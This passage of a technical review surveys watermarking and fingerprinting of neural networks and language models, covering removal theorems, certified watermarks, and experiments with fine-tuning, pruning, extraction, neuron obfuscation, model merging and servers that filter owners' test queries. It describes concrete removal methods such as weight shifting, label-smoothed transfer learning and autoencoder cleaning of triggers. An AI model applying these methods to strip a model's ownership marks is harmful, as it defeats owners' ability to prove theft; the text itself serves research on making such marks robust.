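Raising a token's bias by 5.6 multiplies its odds relative to the other tokens by about 270, so even the model in the second row is probably broken.

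The √log m in the theorem comes from the tail of the normal distribution. The chance of exceeding k falls roughly as e^(−k²/2), which is negligible in m only if k grows faster than √log m. For a real vocabulary the bound is too generous. At a length of σm/√log m, about 6,300 here, the attacker still succeeds about 2% of the time. An owner who wants that chance to be at most 2⁻¹²⁸ can count on the mark surviving changes up to a length of about 950, or eight and a half times the length of the mark. (The printed proof ends with a much weaker bound, √m/√log m, which is shorter than the mark would be at any ordinary σ. The line before it has the bound stated in the theorem.)

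### What a real attacker would believe

The assumed beliefs suit an attacker who knows nothing about the original biases, but real attackers usually know something. Suppose the original biases were scattered around zero, also with standard deviation σ. An attacker who sets every bias to zero then gets a score close to zero, which removes the mark. The resulting model is about σ√m from the original, no farther than the marked model was.

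The problem is worse for the many open language models that have no biases in the last layer. To mark such a model this way, the owner must add a list of biases, and a thief who deletes the list recovers the original model exactly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since its condition fails in both cases. But the scheme is suitable only when the original biases vary much more than the mark does and nobody can look them up in an earlier release.

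### Detection from text alone

If a thief offers only a text interface, the owner can't compute the weight score. Christ and colleagues prove a separate theorem for detection from text, but it covers only attackers who change nothing except the last-layer biases. Under that restriction, the text detector's sum approximates the weight score, because raising a token's bias by a small amount x multiplies its probability by about 1 + x.

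The proof doesn't cover changes to earlier layers, which affect each token differently depending on the prompt. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who removed the mark by changing other layers could use the resulting model to learn how to change the biases alone, but they leave a formal version to future work. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes other layers too, so the text theorem doesn't apply to one of the most common ways people modify a model.

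The theorem also assumes that, at a constant fraction of the steps, the plausible next tokens have roughly equal probabilities and the attacker's changes leave their normalising total about the same. Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, call the evidence "partially rigorous" and consider these assumptions hard to verify. The first assumption is doubtful for computer code, where the next token is often too certain for a small bias to change.

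The numerical guarantee is also weak for short texts. Christ and colleagues bound the chance of missing a marked text by exp(−σ⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. With σ = 0.3, this bound is too loose to be useful until T reaches about 125, but the great majority of responses in their experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

### The OPT experiments

Christ and colleagues tested watermark removal on OPT-6.7B, an open language model. The attacker added its own normally distributed noise to the marked biases, with a standard deviation of one, two or five times σ. The researchers used another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to grade the resulting text out of 100. Unmarked text scored about 60.

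When the attacker's noise was as large as the mark, the detector found the mark in more than 80% of responses for σ of 0.6 or above. With twice as much noise and σ = 1, the quality score fell to zero, but the detector still found the mark in at least half of the responses. Noise of five times σ ruined the text once σ reached 0.6. It also defeated the detector, partly because a damaged model repeats itself and the detector counts each distinct token only once.

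These results agree with the geometry, but random noise is an attack that should fail according to the geometry. The experiments don't include attacks that fine-tune the model or shrink the biases towards zero, which would test the assumptions much better.

Abdalla and Vershynin replace the assumption about beliefs with one about computation. They draw a new perturbation for every token from a mixture of two normal distributions centred on opposite sides of zero along a secret direction. The direction involves only a small random set of tokens. To undo the perturbations, an attacker would have to estimate this direction, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. However, the perturbation changes with every token, so it can't be stored as a fixed list of biases. The owner has to apply it during text generation, and a thief with the complete weights could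 run the model without it.

### Certified watermarks

Verification of a certified watermark provably succeeds as long as an attacker moves the model's weights, in any direction, by less than a set distance called the radius. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2022 paper by Bansal and colleagues among the first to give such a guarantee for classifiers, and extends the approach to text-to-image models.

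The technique is called randomised smoothing. The verifier tests many noisy copies of the suspect model instead of the model itself. To make each copy, the verifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the weights. Let p be the share of copies that show the mark before any attack. If an attacker moves the weights by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with them. When r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that no test can reliably tell which of them a copy came from. Checking for the mark is one such test, so its results can't change much either. After the attack, the share of copies that show the mark is at least

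Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If 99% of copies showed the mark at first, at least 91% still do after a move of σ, 63% after 2σ and 25% after 3σ. A verifier who requires half of the copies to show the mark can certify a radius of about 2.33σ.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's knowledge or computing power. It holds even if the attacker has the owner's key, a case that neither the 2018 theorem nor the theorem of Christ and colleagues covers.

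Qi and colleagues applied the idea to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used image generator. They trained it so that a private classifier's output on its images for the prompt "a photo of a cat" shifts slightly towards "dog". The verifier measures how often this happens in noisy copies of the suspect model and compares the result with an unmarked reference model. The noise is larger in the layers that fine-tuning changes most, so the certified region extends further in those layers. The table compares the certified radius with that of a version using the same noise level in every layer.

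| Noise scale | Radius with uniform noise | Radius with noise adapted to each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.81 | 1.48 |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 1.68 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 1.43 |

The radius is a multiple of the basic noise level, which averages about 0.01 per weight. In layers with average noise, a radius of 1.48 therefore allows a total change of length 0.015. The main network of Stable Diffusion v1.4 has about 860 million weights, so spreading this change evenly would alter each weight by about 0.0000005.

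In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues attacked the watermark with changes to the model of length 0.2 to 0.8. With noisy copies, the verifier still detected the mark in 96.5% of cases at 0.8, at a false alarm rate of one in a million. Without them, it detected nothing even at 0.2. Smoothing helps a great deal, but these attacks were more than ten times larger than the certificate allows in an average layer, so only the experiment supports the claim that the mark survives them. The certificate also uses a looser statistical test than the experiment. At its 5% significance level, an unmarked model would pass about one time in twenty, which is too often for an accusation of theft.

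Distance between weights is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. A thief can reorder the channels within a layer and adjust the next layer to match, which moves the weights far outside the certified radius without changing the model's output on any image. A substitute model trained on the original's outputs has entirely different weights, so the certificate doesn't apply to it. The verifier also needs the suspect model's weights to make the noisy copies, so the method can't be used when the thief offers only a web interface.

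### Removal as a decision problem

Wurm asks whether a suitable unmarked model exists, without modeling an attacker. The problem starts from a network N, a region A of ordinary inputs defined by linear inequalities, a list of trigger inputs outside A with their assigned outputs, and a size limit s. The task is to decide whether some network with at most s nodes agrees with N on all of A but gives a different output on at least one trigger.

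Wurm proves that this problem belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the weights of the new network have a limited number of digits. In the proof, a solver guesses the new network, checks that it agrees with N on A, which is a problem at the first level, and runs it on the triggers. This gives only an upper bound on the difficulty, so the problem could be much easier. Wurm conjectures that it is complete for the second level, and lists both the conjecture and the limit on digits as open questions. Wurm's statement that ownership claims based on watermarks "rest on a Σ₂ᴾ assumption" therefore depends on hardness that has not been proved.

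The problem is trivial if the size limit is slightly larger. A trigger outside A must violate at least one of the inequalities that define A, say a·x ≤ b. A single ReLU unit can compute max(0, a·x − b), which is zero everywhere in A and positive on that trigger. An attacker can add this unit to N, pass its value through one extra unit in each later hidden layer, and add a large multiple of it to one of the outputs. The new network matches N exactly on A and gives a different output on the trigger. Removal can be hard only if s leaves no room for these extra units, and a thief has no reason to keep to such a limit.

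The construction needs the trigger, which Wurm's problem supplies, but an owner's main defence is to keep the trigger secret. The problem also requires exact agreement on ordinary inputs, although a thief would accept a small loss of accuracy. However hard the problem turns out to be, its difficulty is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a real watermark. Wurm considers an attacker who makes small changes to the existing weights more realistic, but doesn't classify that version of the problem.

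In Wurm's formulation, an attacker trying to remove the mark needs just one replacement network that works on all ordinary inputs. Testing a particular attack therefore shows the owner only whether that attack failed. To show that the mark can't be removed, the owner would have to rule out every possible replacement.

### Training an equal model

None of these definitions protects against an attacker who can train an equally good model without the stolen one, because that model would have no mark to remove. Adi and colleagues exclude this case by limiting the attacker's time, and Christ and colleagues by limiting what the attacker knows about good text. A certificate excludes it by limiting how far the weights may move.

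A stolen model makes it cheaper to train an equal one, so even a thief who could not afford to train from scratch may be able to do it. In the 2018 game, the attacker gets correct labels from f. A real thief can get nearly correct ones from the stolen model, and then needs neither the owner's training data nor anyone to label pictures by hand. Yang and colleagues trained a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, using only pictures from another public dataset. The copy reached 81.37% accuracy, compared with 85.71% for the original. A memorised trigger set would probably not carry over to such a copy.

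## Verification after the model is changed: experiments

The available proofs don't cover most of the changes a thief is likely to make to a model, so the evidence that watermarks survive is mainly experimental. Researchers watermark a model, then measure its accuracy and watermark success rate before and after an attack. The attack succeeds if the watermark success rate falls below a threshold while accuracy stays close to the original. Researchers choose both the threshold and the acceptable loss of accuracy, and these choices can determine whether an attack counts as successful.

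### Choosing a threshold

In the 2021 survey *SoK*, Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarks for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against 29 methods of altering or copying a model. They counted a watermark as removed only if the attacker's model lost at most five percentage points of accuracy. The papers that proposed the watermarks gave no method for setting a verification threshold, so Lukas and colleagues tried 100 random keys on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. They set each threshold at the score that an unmarked model would exceed 5% of the time. For the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, the thresholds were 15.04% on CIFAR-10 and 0.66% on ImageNet.

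Simple arithmetic predicts the CIFAR-10 figure. With 100 random labels from ten classes, an unrelated model matches ten on average, with a standard deviation of three, and exceeds about 15 matches 5% of the time. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the expected number of matches is 0.1, and a threshold of 0.66% means that one match in 100 counts as a watermark. An unrelated model has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one match, which is nearly 10%, or about twice the intended false alarm rate of 5%. Even 5% would be far too high for an accusation of theft. However, a low threshold makes a removal test strict, because the attacker has to erase almost every trace of the mark.

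The verification rule in the 2018 paper allows the owner only about six misses in 100, which makes it much stricter than the other test. A CIFAR-10 model that still matches half of the images would fail the 2018 rule but easily pass the other test.

### Fine-tuning

In the 2018 experiments, Adi and colleagues gave the attacker as many training examples and as many passes over them as the owner had used. They tried four kinds of fine-tuning, in which the attacker updated either the last layer or all layers, and either kept the existing last layer or first randomized its weights. When the owner had trained the mark in from the start, the network matched roughly as many trigger images after each kind of fine-tuning as before. Marks added to a finished network were weaker, and on CIFAR-100, randomizing the last layer and retraining all layers removed much of the mark.

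They also retrained marked networks for a different task:

| Original task | New task | Accuracy on new task | Trigger images still matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 81.87% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.53% | 24% |

Running the trigger images required putting the original output layer back, because the new layer has different classes. An owner who can only query the suspect model couldn't do this.

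All three networks fail the paper's verification rule, which would require about 94, 74 and 67 matches out of 100, respectively. But none of their scores could plausibly arise by chance. The probability that an unrelated ten-class model would reach 72 matches is below 10⁻⁴⁸, as is the probability that an unrelated 1,000-class model would reach 24. A rule based on the probability of matching by chance would have identified all three networks as copies.

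Later schemes keep more of the mark, at least in their designers' own tests. During 100 passes of fine-tuning by Lv and colleagues, models marked with MEA-Defender kept a success rate above 70%, against a threshold of 30%. Yang and colleagues repeated the four kinds of fine-tuning on DeepTracer. The hardest case was again CIFAR-100 with a new last layer and all layers retrained, where the success rate was 56.70% against a threshold of 20%.

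Their tests with new tasks are less informative. When they retrained CIFAR-100 models to recognise 100 classes from ImageNet, the average success rate was 74.48%, but the models classified only 8.72% of the new pictures correctly, which would make them useless to a thief. The move from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 is a better test, with an average accuracy of 66.47% and a success rate of 92.36%. After the same move, MEA-Defender had a success rate of 67.50% and an accuracy of 77.50%.

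### Pruning and quantisation

Pruning sets a model's smallest weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Companies use both to make models cheaper to run, so an owner has to expect them even from people who aren't trying to remove anything. Yang and colleagues quantised their marked models with these results:

| Bits per weight | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 success rate | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 success rate |
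|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.45% | 100% | 50.91% | 100% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 100% | 44.28% | 100% |
| 3 | 76.43% | 100% | 1.76% | 84.10% |
| 2 | 10.04% | 0.05% | 1.00% | 0% |

At three-bit precision, the CIFAR-10 model lost nine points of accuracy but kept its watermark intact. The CIFAR-100 model was useless at that precision, but it still gave the watermark's label to most of the collages. Pruning removed the watermark from the CIFAR-10 model only when 90% of the weights were gone, and from the CIFAR-100 model only when all of them were. In Lv and colleagues' tests, pruning 80% of the weights reduced some models to an average accuracy of 20.45%, while the watermark's success rate stayed above 63.90%.

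Both attacks damage everything the network has learned rather than targeting the watermark, so a watermark that shares neurons with the ordinary task should last about as long as the network's performance on that task. A watermark that fails these tests is of little use to an owner, but passing them is weak evidence that it would survive an attack by a thief who knows how the scheme works.

### Rewriting the weights

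Weight shifting, an attack in *SoK*, shows how much such knowledge can help. It mainly targeted Uchida, a scheme that hides a message in one layer's filters, the small grids of weights that the network slides across a picture. To read the message, the owner averages the filters, multiplies the average by a secret matrix, and takes each bit from the sign of one resulting number.

An attacker can use weight shifting without knowing the matrix. If W̄ is the average filter, the attacker subtracts λW̄ from every filter, which changes the average to (1 − λ)W̄. At λ = 1 the average is zero and the watermark can't be read, and above 1 every sign in the average flips. The attacker also adds a little noise and then fine-tunes the model to restore its accuracy. Weight shifting was the only attack on the weights in the study that removed the Uchida watermark, and it did so on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

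A thief can also change the weights without changing any of the model's answers, for example by reordering the neurons in a layer. In *SoK*, this removed the DeepSigns watermark, which stores its message in the activity of particular neurons. The other ten schemes survived it.

In 2023, Yan and colleagues extended the idea to adding neurons, under the name neural structural obfuscation. They used three kinds of edit:

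- Zero injection adds neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, so that they contribute nothing.
- Clique injection adds a group of neurons with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights that sum to zero. They are active, but their effects cancel.
- Splitting replaces one neuron with several copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original. A neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.6 could become three copies with weights of 0.2.

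The attacker shuffles and rescales the neurons, so a white-box verifier that expects the message in certain positions reads the wrong weights. Watermarks based on a trigger set aren't affected, because the model's outputs don't change.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, applied these edits to nine white-box watermarks in four types of image network, making the eligible layers about 20% wider. The extracted messages agreed with the owner's at a rate of 0.91 to 1.00 before the attack and 0.38 to 0.63 afterwards, which is about what guessing gives. The networks' accuracy didn't change.

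They then reversed the damage with a method called CANON. It runs test inputs through the altered network and groups neurons that switch on and off together. Within each group, it looks for neurons whose activity is proportional, since these are probably copies. It deletes these neurons if their combined outgoing weights are close to zero for every later layer that uses them, and otherwise merges them into one. Each deletion or merger also requires changes to later layers. The method usually took less than a minute. The agreement returned to its original value for all nine watermarks in all four networks.

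That result depends on a reference copy of the model from before the attack. After removing the extra neurons, the verifier matches the remaining ones to those in the reference, allowing for changes in order and scale. Without this matching, agreement stayed between 0.33 and 0.61 for eight of the nine watermarks, while RIGA recovered to between 0.90 and 0.99. The other eight probably stayed low because CANON can find the neurons the attacker added but can't recover the original order of the rest.

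Requiring a reference is realistic because an owner normally has the original file, but it makes the watermark less important. If nearly every neuron in a suspect model matches one in the owner's file, that is strong evidence of copying even without a watermark. The watermark could still help show which file came first if the owner had dated the key.

Jiang and colleagues tested only on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, because they argue that their method works on the network's structure and hardly depends on the data. That is reasonable for edits that leave the network's answers exactly unchanged. But a thief who fine-tuned the model after splitting its neurons might make the copies drift apart until they no longer looked proportional. CANON also stops at layers that mix channels, such as the attention layers language models rely on, so the results don't carry over to those models.

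### Why unrelated marks fade in a copy

A copy trained on a model's answers rarely inherits an unrelated trigger set, because the thief's queries look like ordinary pictures. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which penalises the copy only for disagreeing with the original on the thief's queries. A watermark in the weights is even less likely to survive, since the copy may not have a layer of the right shape to read the message from.

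In *SoK*, training a new model on the stolen model's answers removed most of the eleven watermarks. The most effective method was what Lukas and colleagues call transfer learning, in which the attacker takes a public model trained for another task and trains it further on pictures labelled by the stolen model. On ImageNet, this removed all but two of the watermarks. Combining it with label smoothing, which mixes each label with a small probability for every other class, removed all eleven on both datasets while keeping the loss of accuracy within the five-point limit.

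For most of the schemes, an attacker could lose less accuracy than that limit allowed. When the attacker and defender each chose their best settings from a list, the best attack on each scheme lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by at most two points for ten of the schemes and three for the other. The attacks were also cheap. Training an ImageNet model from scratch took 100 hours on one graphics processor, about $43 at the rental prices of the time, while transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10.

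The attacker needed a lot of suitable pictures, though they didn't have to be labelled. About 5,000 were enough for CIFAR-10, but ImageNet needed at least 500,000. Pictures from an unrelated collection didn't work, because almost all of the watermarks survived on CIFAR-10 and the copies weren't accurate on ImageNet.

(The paper also says that transfer learning alone removes every mark on CIFAR-10. Its detailed results list DAWN as an exception, and the text names a different attack as the only one that removed DAWN there.)

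Entangled Watermarks, the scheme against which the attacker lost three points on ImageNet, tries to make the network process marked and ordinary pictures in the same way. It survived ordinary retraining on both datasets but not transfer learning. Lukas and colleagues suggest that it stores the mark in low-level features, such as edges and textures. A pre-trained model already has its own low-level features, so it doesn't have to learn them from the stolen model's answers as a model trained from scratch does.

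### Tying the mark to the task

MEA-Defender and DeepTracer are both designed to make the watermark part of what a thief has to copy. Their trigger images combine pictures from the model's own classes, so the thief's queries contain the same features as the triggers.

In MEA-Defender's CIFAR-10 example, the owner combines a picture of an automobile with one of an airplane and labels the result "bird". The training objective has one term that rewards the label "bird" and another that keeps the model's full output on the combined picture close to its outputs on real automobiles and airplanes. The two terms conflict, so an algorithm adjusts their weights during training. When Lv and colleagues used the label term alone, the success rate was 80.80% on the marked model and 26.95% on a copy. With both terms, the rates were 100% and 76.20%. Without the second term, the model can learn the trigger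 as a separate exception, which a copy is less likely to learn.

Across five tasks with images, text and speech, copies of ordinary classifiers had an average success rate of 82.84%. The lowest was 59.20%, for a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. In these tests, the attacker could see the probability that the model assigns to every class. Lv and colleagues say that the mark doesn't survive if the attacker sees only the top label, because the label alone omits most of the information about how closely an input resembles the other classes.

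Yang and colleagues used Knockoff, an attack that copies a model by sending it public pictures, to compare DeepTracer with earlier schemes. The table gives the success rates on the copies.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10, all probabilities | CIFAR-10, label only | CIFAR-100, all probabilities | CIFAR-100, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 43.78% | 25.18% | 1.52% | 1.08% |
| MEA-Defender | 92.15% | 36.17% | 0% | 0% |
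| DeepTracer | 98.75% | 74.70% | 100% | 100% |

DeepTracer clearly did best, although its designers ran the comparison and chose its test pictures by simulating this kind of theft. The abstract images did better on CIFAR-10 than the theory suggests, since an unmarked model matched only 9.66% of them. Queries from a varied public collection may reveal something about how the model treats unusual pictures. The abstract-image mark almost disappeared on CIFAR-100.

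The copies in this comparison were not very accurate. The marked DeepTracer models were 85.59% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 50.72% accurate on CIFAR-100, and each of the four copies scored between nine and twenty points lower. By the standard in *SoK*, none of these thefts succeeded. The loss of accuracy was larger on ImageNet, where copies kept more than 99% of the mark but classified only about 19% of the pictures correctly, compared with 57% to 64% for the originals.

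Yang and colleagues made better copies of a CIFAR-10 model by querying it with CIFAR-10 images. They used five architectures for the copies. The original model's accuracy was 85.71%.

| Architecture of the copy | Accuracy | Watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-like (same as the original) | 83.49% | 83.45% |
| AlexNet | 83.26% | 71.45% |
| VGG16 | 82.08% | 58.50% |
| ResNet18 | 81.16% | 51.65% |
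| DenseNet161 | 83.30% | 42.30% |

All five copies are within five points of the original, so these are the most realistic thefts in the paper, and the mark is weaker in them than in most of the others. Yang and colleagues note that the success rate falls as the copy's network gets deeper. A thief can choose a deeper network and lose little accuracy. The DenseNet161 copy is almost as accurate as the one with the original architecture but has about half of the watermark. Its score is still twice the threshold and far above that of any unmarked model they tested, so an owner would have good grounds for an accusation.

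The choice of queries matters even more. When the thief queried the model with TinyImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 pictures, a DenseNet161 copy had a success rate of 99.70% and an accuracy of 78.98%. Yang and colleagues suggest that varied pictures contain more of the features that make up the collages. The mark also survived a second theft, in which copies of a copy had success rates between 89.30% and 100%, depending on the architectures and on whether the second thief saw probabilities or only labels.

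A stolen copy carries a weaker watermark when the attacker copies only some of the classes or makes fewer queries. When an attacker copied only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding the four source classes, the copy reached 74.20% accuracy on those ten, and the watermark's success rate was 27.60%. On a CIFAR-10 copy, the success rate was 31.45% with 200,000 queries, compared with more than 90% with a million.

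DeepTracer's tests with new tasks are labelled "transfer learning" and cite the 2021 survey, but they use a different attack from the survey's. Yang and colleagues retrained the marked model for a new task, whereas the survey's attack, which defeated Entangled Watermarks, starts from a separate model that never contained the mark. Whether DeepTracer would withstand the survey's attack is unclear. Its collages depend more on recognisable objects than on edges and textures, which should help, but the same reasoning would have favoured the schemes that the attack has already defeated.

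### Tests on language models

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning and merging as the usual changes to test on language-model fingerprints, most of which rely on a secret prompt. Merging combines the weights of two models with the same architecture, in the simplest case by averaging them:

θ = αθ_marked + (1 − α)θ_donor.

If two models come from the same base and only one is watermarked, averaging their weights equally halves every change that watermarking made to the weights. Averaging requires no training, and people routinely use it to combine the skills of two models.

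The results depend heavily on the secret prompt. In *DNF*'s tests, Chain&Hash, which uses natural-sounding questions, largely disappeared when models were merged in equal parts, and further fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 0%. IF, which uses rare tokens, was much more robust to merging and kept a 100% success rate after fine-tuning. Later training seldom includes rare tokens, so it is unlikely to change the model's response to them. *ForgetMark* also reports that IF survives merging better than Chain&Hash, and that its own mark, which uses forgotten facts, does better than both. But that mark fades as fine-tuning continues, because the model gradually returns to its original answers.

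IF looks much weaker in another comparison. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) fine-tuned three models on French conversations, a test chosen because it should be particularly hard on the paper's own mark. That mark kept a 100% success rate on all three models, while IF's rate was 0% on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B, and 40% on Llama 3.1 8B. The same fingerprint can therefore survive one round of fine-tuning completely and another hardly at all, depending on the model and the data. Results such as those of *R-CoT* (2026), which puts its mark in a model's reasoning steps, should be read with caution for this reason. Its detection rate never fell below 95.73% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, but the test used only one dataset, which R-CoT's designers chose.

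These comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival mark. The strongest independent evidence is *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), which tailors attacks to the specific weaknesses of several popular fingerprints whose designers had claimed robustness to fine-tuning or merging. The attacks completely bypassed verification for most of these fingerprints while keeping the model useful. They work mainly by detecting the owner's queries or suppressing the telltale answers, so a thief may not need to remove the mark from the weights.

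These experiments have paid less attention to distillation. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists it among the stresses on trigger-based marks, and recommends also testing the marks against backdoor repair and unlearning. A secret prompt made of rare tokens is about as far from ordinary customer questions as an abstract image is from a photograph, so the mark would probably fade in a distilled copy for the same reason. The prompt's distance from ordinary questions, which protects IF from fine-tuning, would then also keep the mark out of the copy.

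Marks that affect all of a model's text avoid that problem, but merging can still weaken them. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a way to train such a mark into open weights so that it stays detectable after every merging method tested. An earlier version of the technique did not achieve this. Such a mark identifies text, though, so an owner would need further evidence to connect it to a claim on the model.

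### What failed attacks can show

One attack that works reliably and needs few resources shows that a scheme doesn't meet the formal requirement, but no number of failed attacks can show that it does.

Part of the difficulty is the number of runs needed. If an attack fails in 1,000 independent runs, its true success rate is probably below 0.3%, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Supporting a bound of 2⁻¹²⁸ in the same way would take about 10³⁹ runs. Most of the experiments above report no more than a few.

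Untested attacks are a bigger problem. The Uchida watermark survived every change tried on the model's weights until someone designed an attack around how it stores its message. Two watermarks in the 2021 survey survived transfer learning on ImageNet but failed when the attacker also smoothed the labels. With 29 attack methods, there are 812 ways to apply two different ones in sequence and 21,924 ways to apply three, before counting their settings. A designer who tests each method separately covers very few of these possibilities and has no incentive to look for a combination that defeats the watermark.

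Experiments are still good evidence about specific threats. They can show that a customer's routine compression won't erase a mark, or that one scheme withstands a known attack better than another. They can also identify the cause of a result. When Lv and colleagues removed one term from the training objective, the mark stopped transferring to copies.

To make such tests more demanding, Lukas and colleagues recommend using datasets with large images and many classes as well as small datasets, explaining how the threshold was set, and letting both the owner and the attacker choose their best settings. They also recommend reporting the attacker's data and computing time, and checking accuracy for each class, because some watermarks make a model forget one class completely, which lowers overall accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.1 percentage points.

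A harder test for DeepTracer would be to train a pre-trained DenseNet161 on CIFAR-10 images, using smoothed labels from the marked model. These are all ordinary choices for a thief, and changing the architecture alone reduced the success rate to 42.30%.

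## Verification when the test queries are changed

An owner who tests a suspect model through its web interface sends the test images to a computer that the model's operator controls. The operator can blur or compress every upload, send unusual images to a different model, replace some answers, or refuse to answer. None of this changes the stolen model's weights, so verification can fail even though the watermark is intact.

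### A condition for altered queries

Liu, Wu and Zhang (2022), in *Robust and Imperceptible Black-box DNN Watermarking Based on Fourier Perturbation Analysis*, wrote this possibility into their verification rule. Their trigger pictures are ordinary pictures with small changes to some of their frequencies. A leaked model M₂ passes if its share of wrong answers on the trigger set T is at most a threshold δ:

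1 − (1/|T|) · (number of i with M₂(xᵢ) = yᵢ) ≤ δ,

where yᵢ is the label assigned to trigger picture xᵢ. They then replaced xᵢ with x′ᵢ, the picture that reaches the model after the attacker has altered it, and required the rule to hold for the altered pictures too. Many earlier methods, they note, had not considered this.

DeepTracer has the same requirement in the second half of its robustness condition:

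Verify(f_w, V′k) = 1 for V′k = Attack(Vk).

Both formulas need a limit like the one in the condition for altered models, requiring the server to still work well for ordinary users. Otherwise, the server could defeat any watermark by replacing every uploaded image with a black square.

The notation Attack(Vk) also suggests that the attacker already has the test pictures and alters only those. A real server receives them mixed with everyone else's uploads. It can alter every upload, which gives its customers worse answers, or it can try to pick out the test pictures, which requires a good detector.

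A server can also change the answers it returns. The scheme of Liu, Wu and Zhang gives all trigger pictures a new label that no ordinary picture has, so a ten-class classifier gets an eleventh output. This helps the model keep its accuracy, but it also makes verification easy to evade for a thief who has the model file. The thief's server can return the next most likely label whenever the eleventh ranks first. Every ownership test then fails, and customers get answers at least as good as before.

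### Changing the model and the queries together

DeepTracer states its conditions for altered models and altered pictures separately. A real suspect can alter both at once, so the requirement should be

Verify(Attack₁(f_w), Attack₂(Vk)) = 1.

The 2022 rule already had this form, because M₂ is a leaked model that the thief has probably tampered with.

To add the limit on service quality, it helps to treat the suspect's whole service as one program S. It includes the altered model, any treatment of the uploads and any rule for changing or refusing answers. In the simplest case S(x) = f′(g(x)), where g is the treatment and f′ the altered model. With f as the ground truth and α as the loss of accuracy that a thief would accept, the joint condition is:

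if Pr[S(x) = f(x)] ≥ Pr[f_w(x) = f(x)] − α for ordinary inputs x, then Verify(S, Vk) = 1.

As with changes to the model alone, this should hold for every S that a suspect could build from f_w with limited effort.

The 2018 game for unremovability covers some changes to the test queries, such as blurring. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A network layer can compute this average, so a thief could submit an altered model with the blur as its first layer. The game doesn't cover a server whose answers depend on all the queries a customer has sent so far.

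Passing the two separate tests doesn't guarantee passing the joint one, because each attack can lower the same success rate. DeepTracer's success rate on an accurate copy with the DenseNet161 architecture was 42.30%. In the separate tests of altered pictures, blur lowered the success rate on original marked models to 70.55% at worst, and noise to 64.15%. If these losses multiplied, a server that ran the copy and applied both treatments would score 0.423 × 0.7055 × 0.6415, or 19.1%, just below the 20% threshold. This is a rough estimate, since the losses may not multiply and both treatments would also reduce accuracy somewhat.

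Retraining can reduce that loss of accuracy. When Yang and colleagues cropped the pictures heavily, the success rate fell below the threshold, but the model, which hadn't been trained for heavy cropping, became useless for its ordinary task. A thief could first fine-tune the model on cropped pictures to recover some of the accuracy, then have the server crop every upload. It is an open question whether the watermark would survive this kind of attack, which the joint condition is meant to cover.

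### Query modification

*Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019) introduced query modification as a separate category of attack. It described any attempt to defeat verification as a function that takes the marked model and a query and returns a changed answer. Model modification returns f̃(x), where f̃ is the altered model, and query modification returns f(x̃), where x̃ is the altered query. All previously published attacks on these watermarks had modified the model.

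One attack uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures tends to lose details that ordinary pictures don't contain. The server uses it to decide whether an upload looks like a trigger and, if so, to clean it. Suppose the owner has trained the model to label a dog as a cat whenever the word "TEST" is stamped on the picture. The autoencoder removes the word, so the model labels the picture "dog" and the ownership test fails.

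In tests on four image datasets, no existing watermark stayed reliably verifiable under both kinds of attack. Namba and Sakuma instead used unaltered training pictures as triggers and changed only their labels. The server receives the pictures without labels, so it has nothing to clean and nothing unusual to detect in them. To protect the watermark against changes to the model, they trained the model with exponential weighting, which makes predictions depend mainly on large weights, so pruning damages the watermark less.

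A server can still catch such triggers by comparing the stolen model's answers with those of a second model. If the stolen model is 94% accurate and the thief has independently trained a second that is 80% accurate, they disagree on at most 26% of ordinary pictures. On the triggers, the stolen model always gives the wrong label, while the second model should give the right one about 80% of the time, so they should disagree on at least about 80%. A batch of 50 pictures would therefore produce at most about 13 disagreements if it came from an ordinary customer and at least about 40 if it came from the owner. The thief can then use the second model to answer the owner. Training the second model requires some labelled data and computation, but much less than training a model as good as the stolen one.

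### Filtering DeepTracer's collages

DeepTracer's collages look unusual, even though they are made of ordinary pictures. Yang and colleagues tested how well two standard anomaly detectors recognised them. Isolation Forest, which looks for inputs that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest, flagged at most 6.55% of the collages. Local Outlier Factor, which looks for inputs in sparser surroundings than their neighbours, did better, and the table gives its results on original marked models.

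| Dataset | Ordinary pictures flagged | Collages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.20% | 37.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30% | 17.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.60% | 15.87% |

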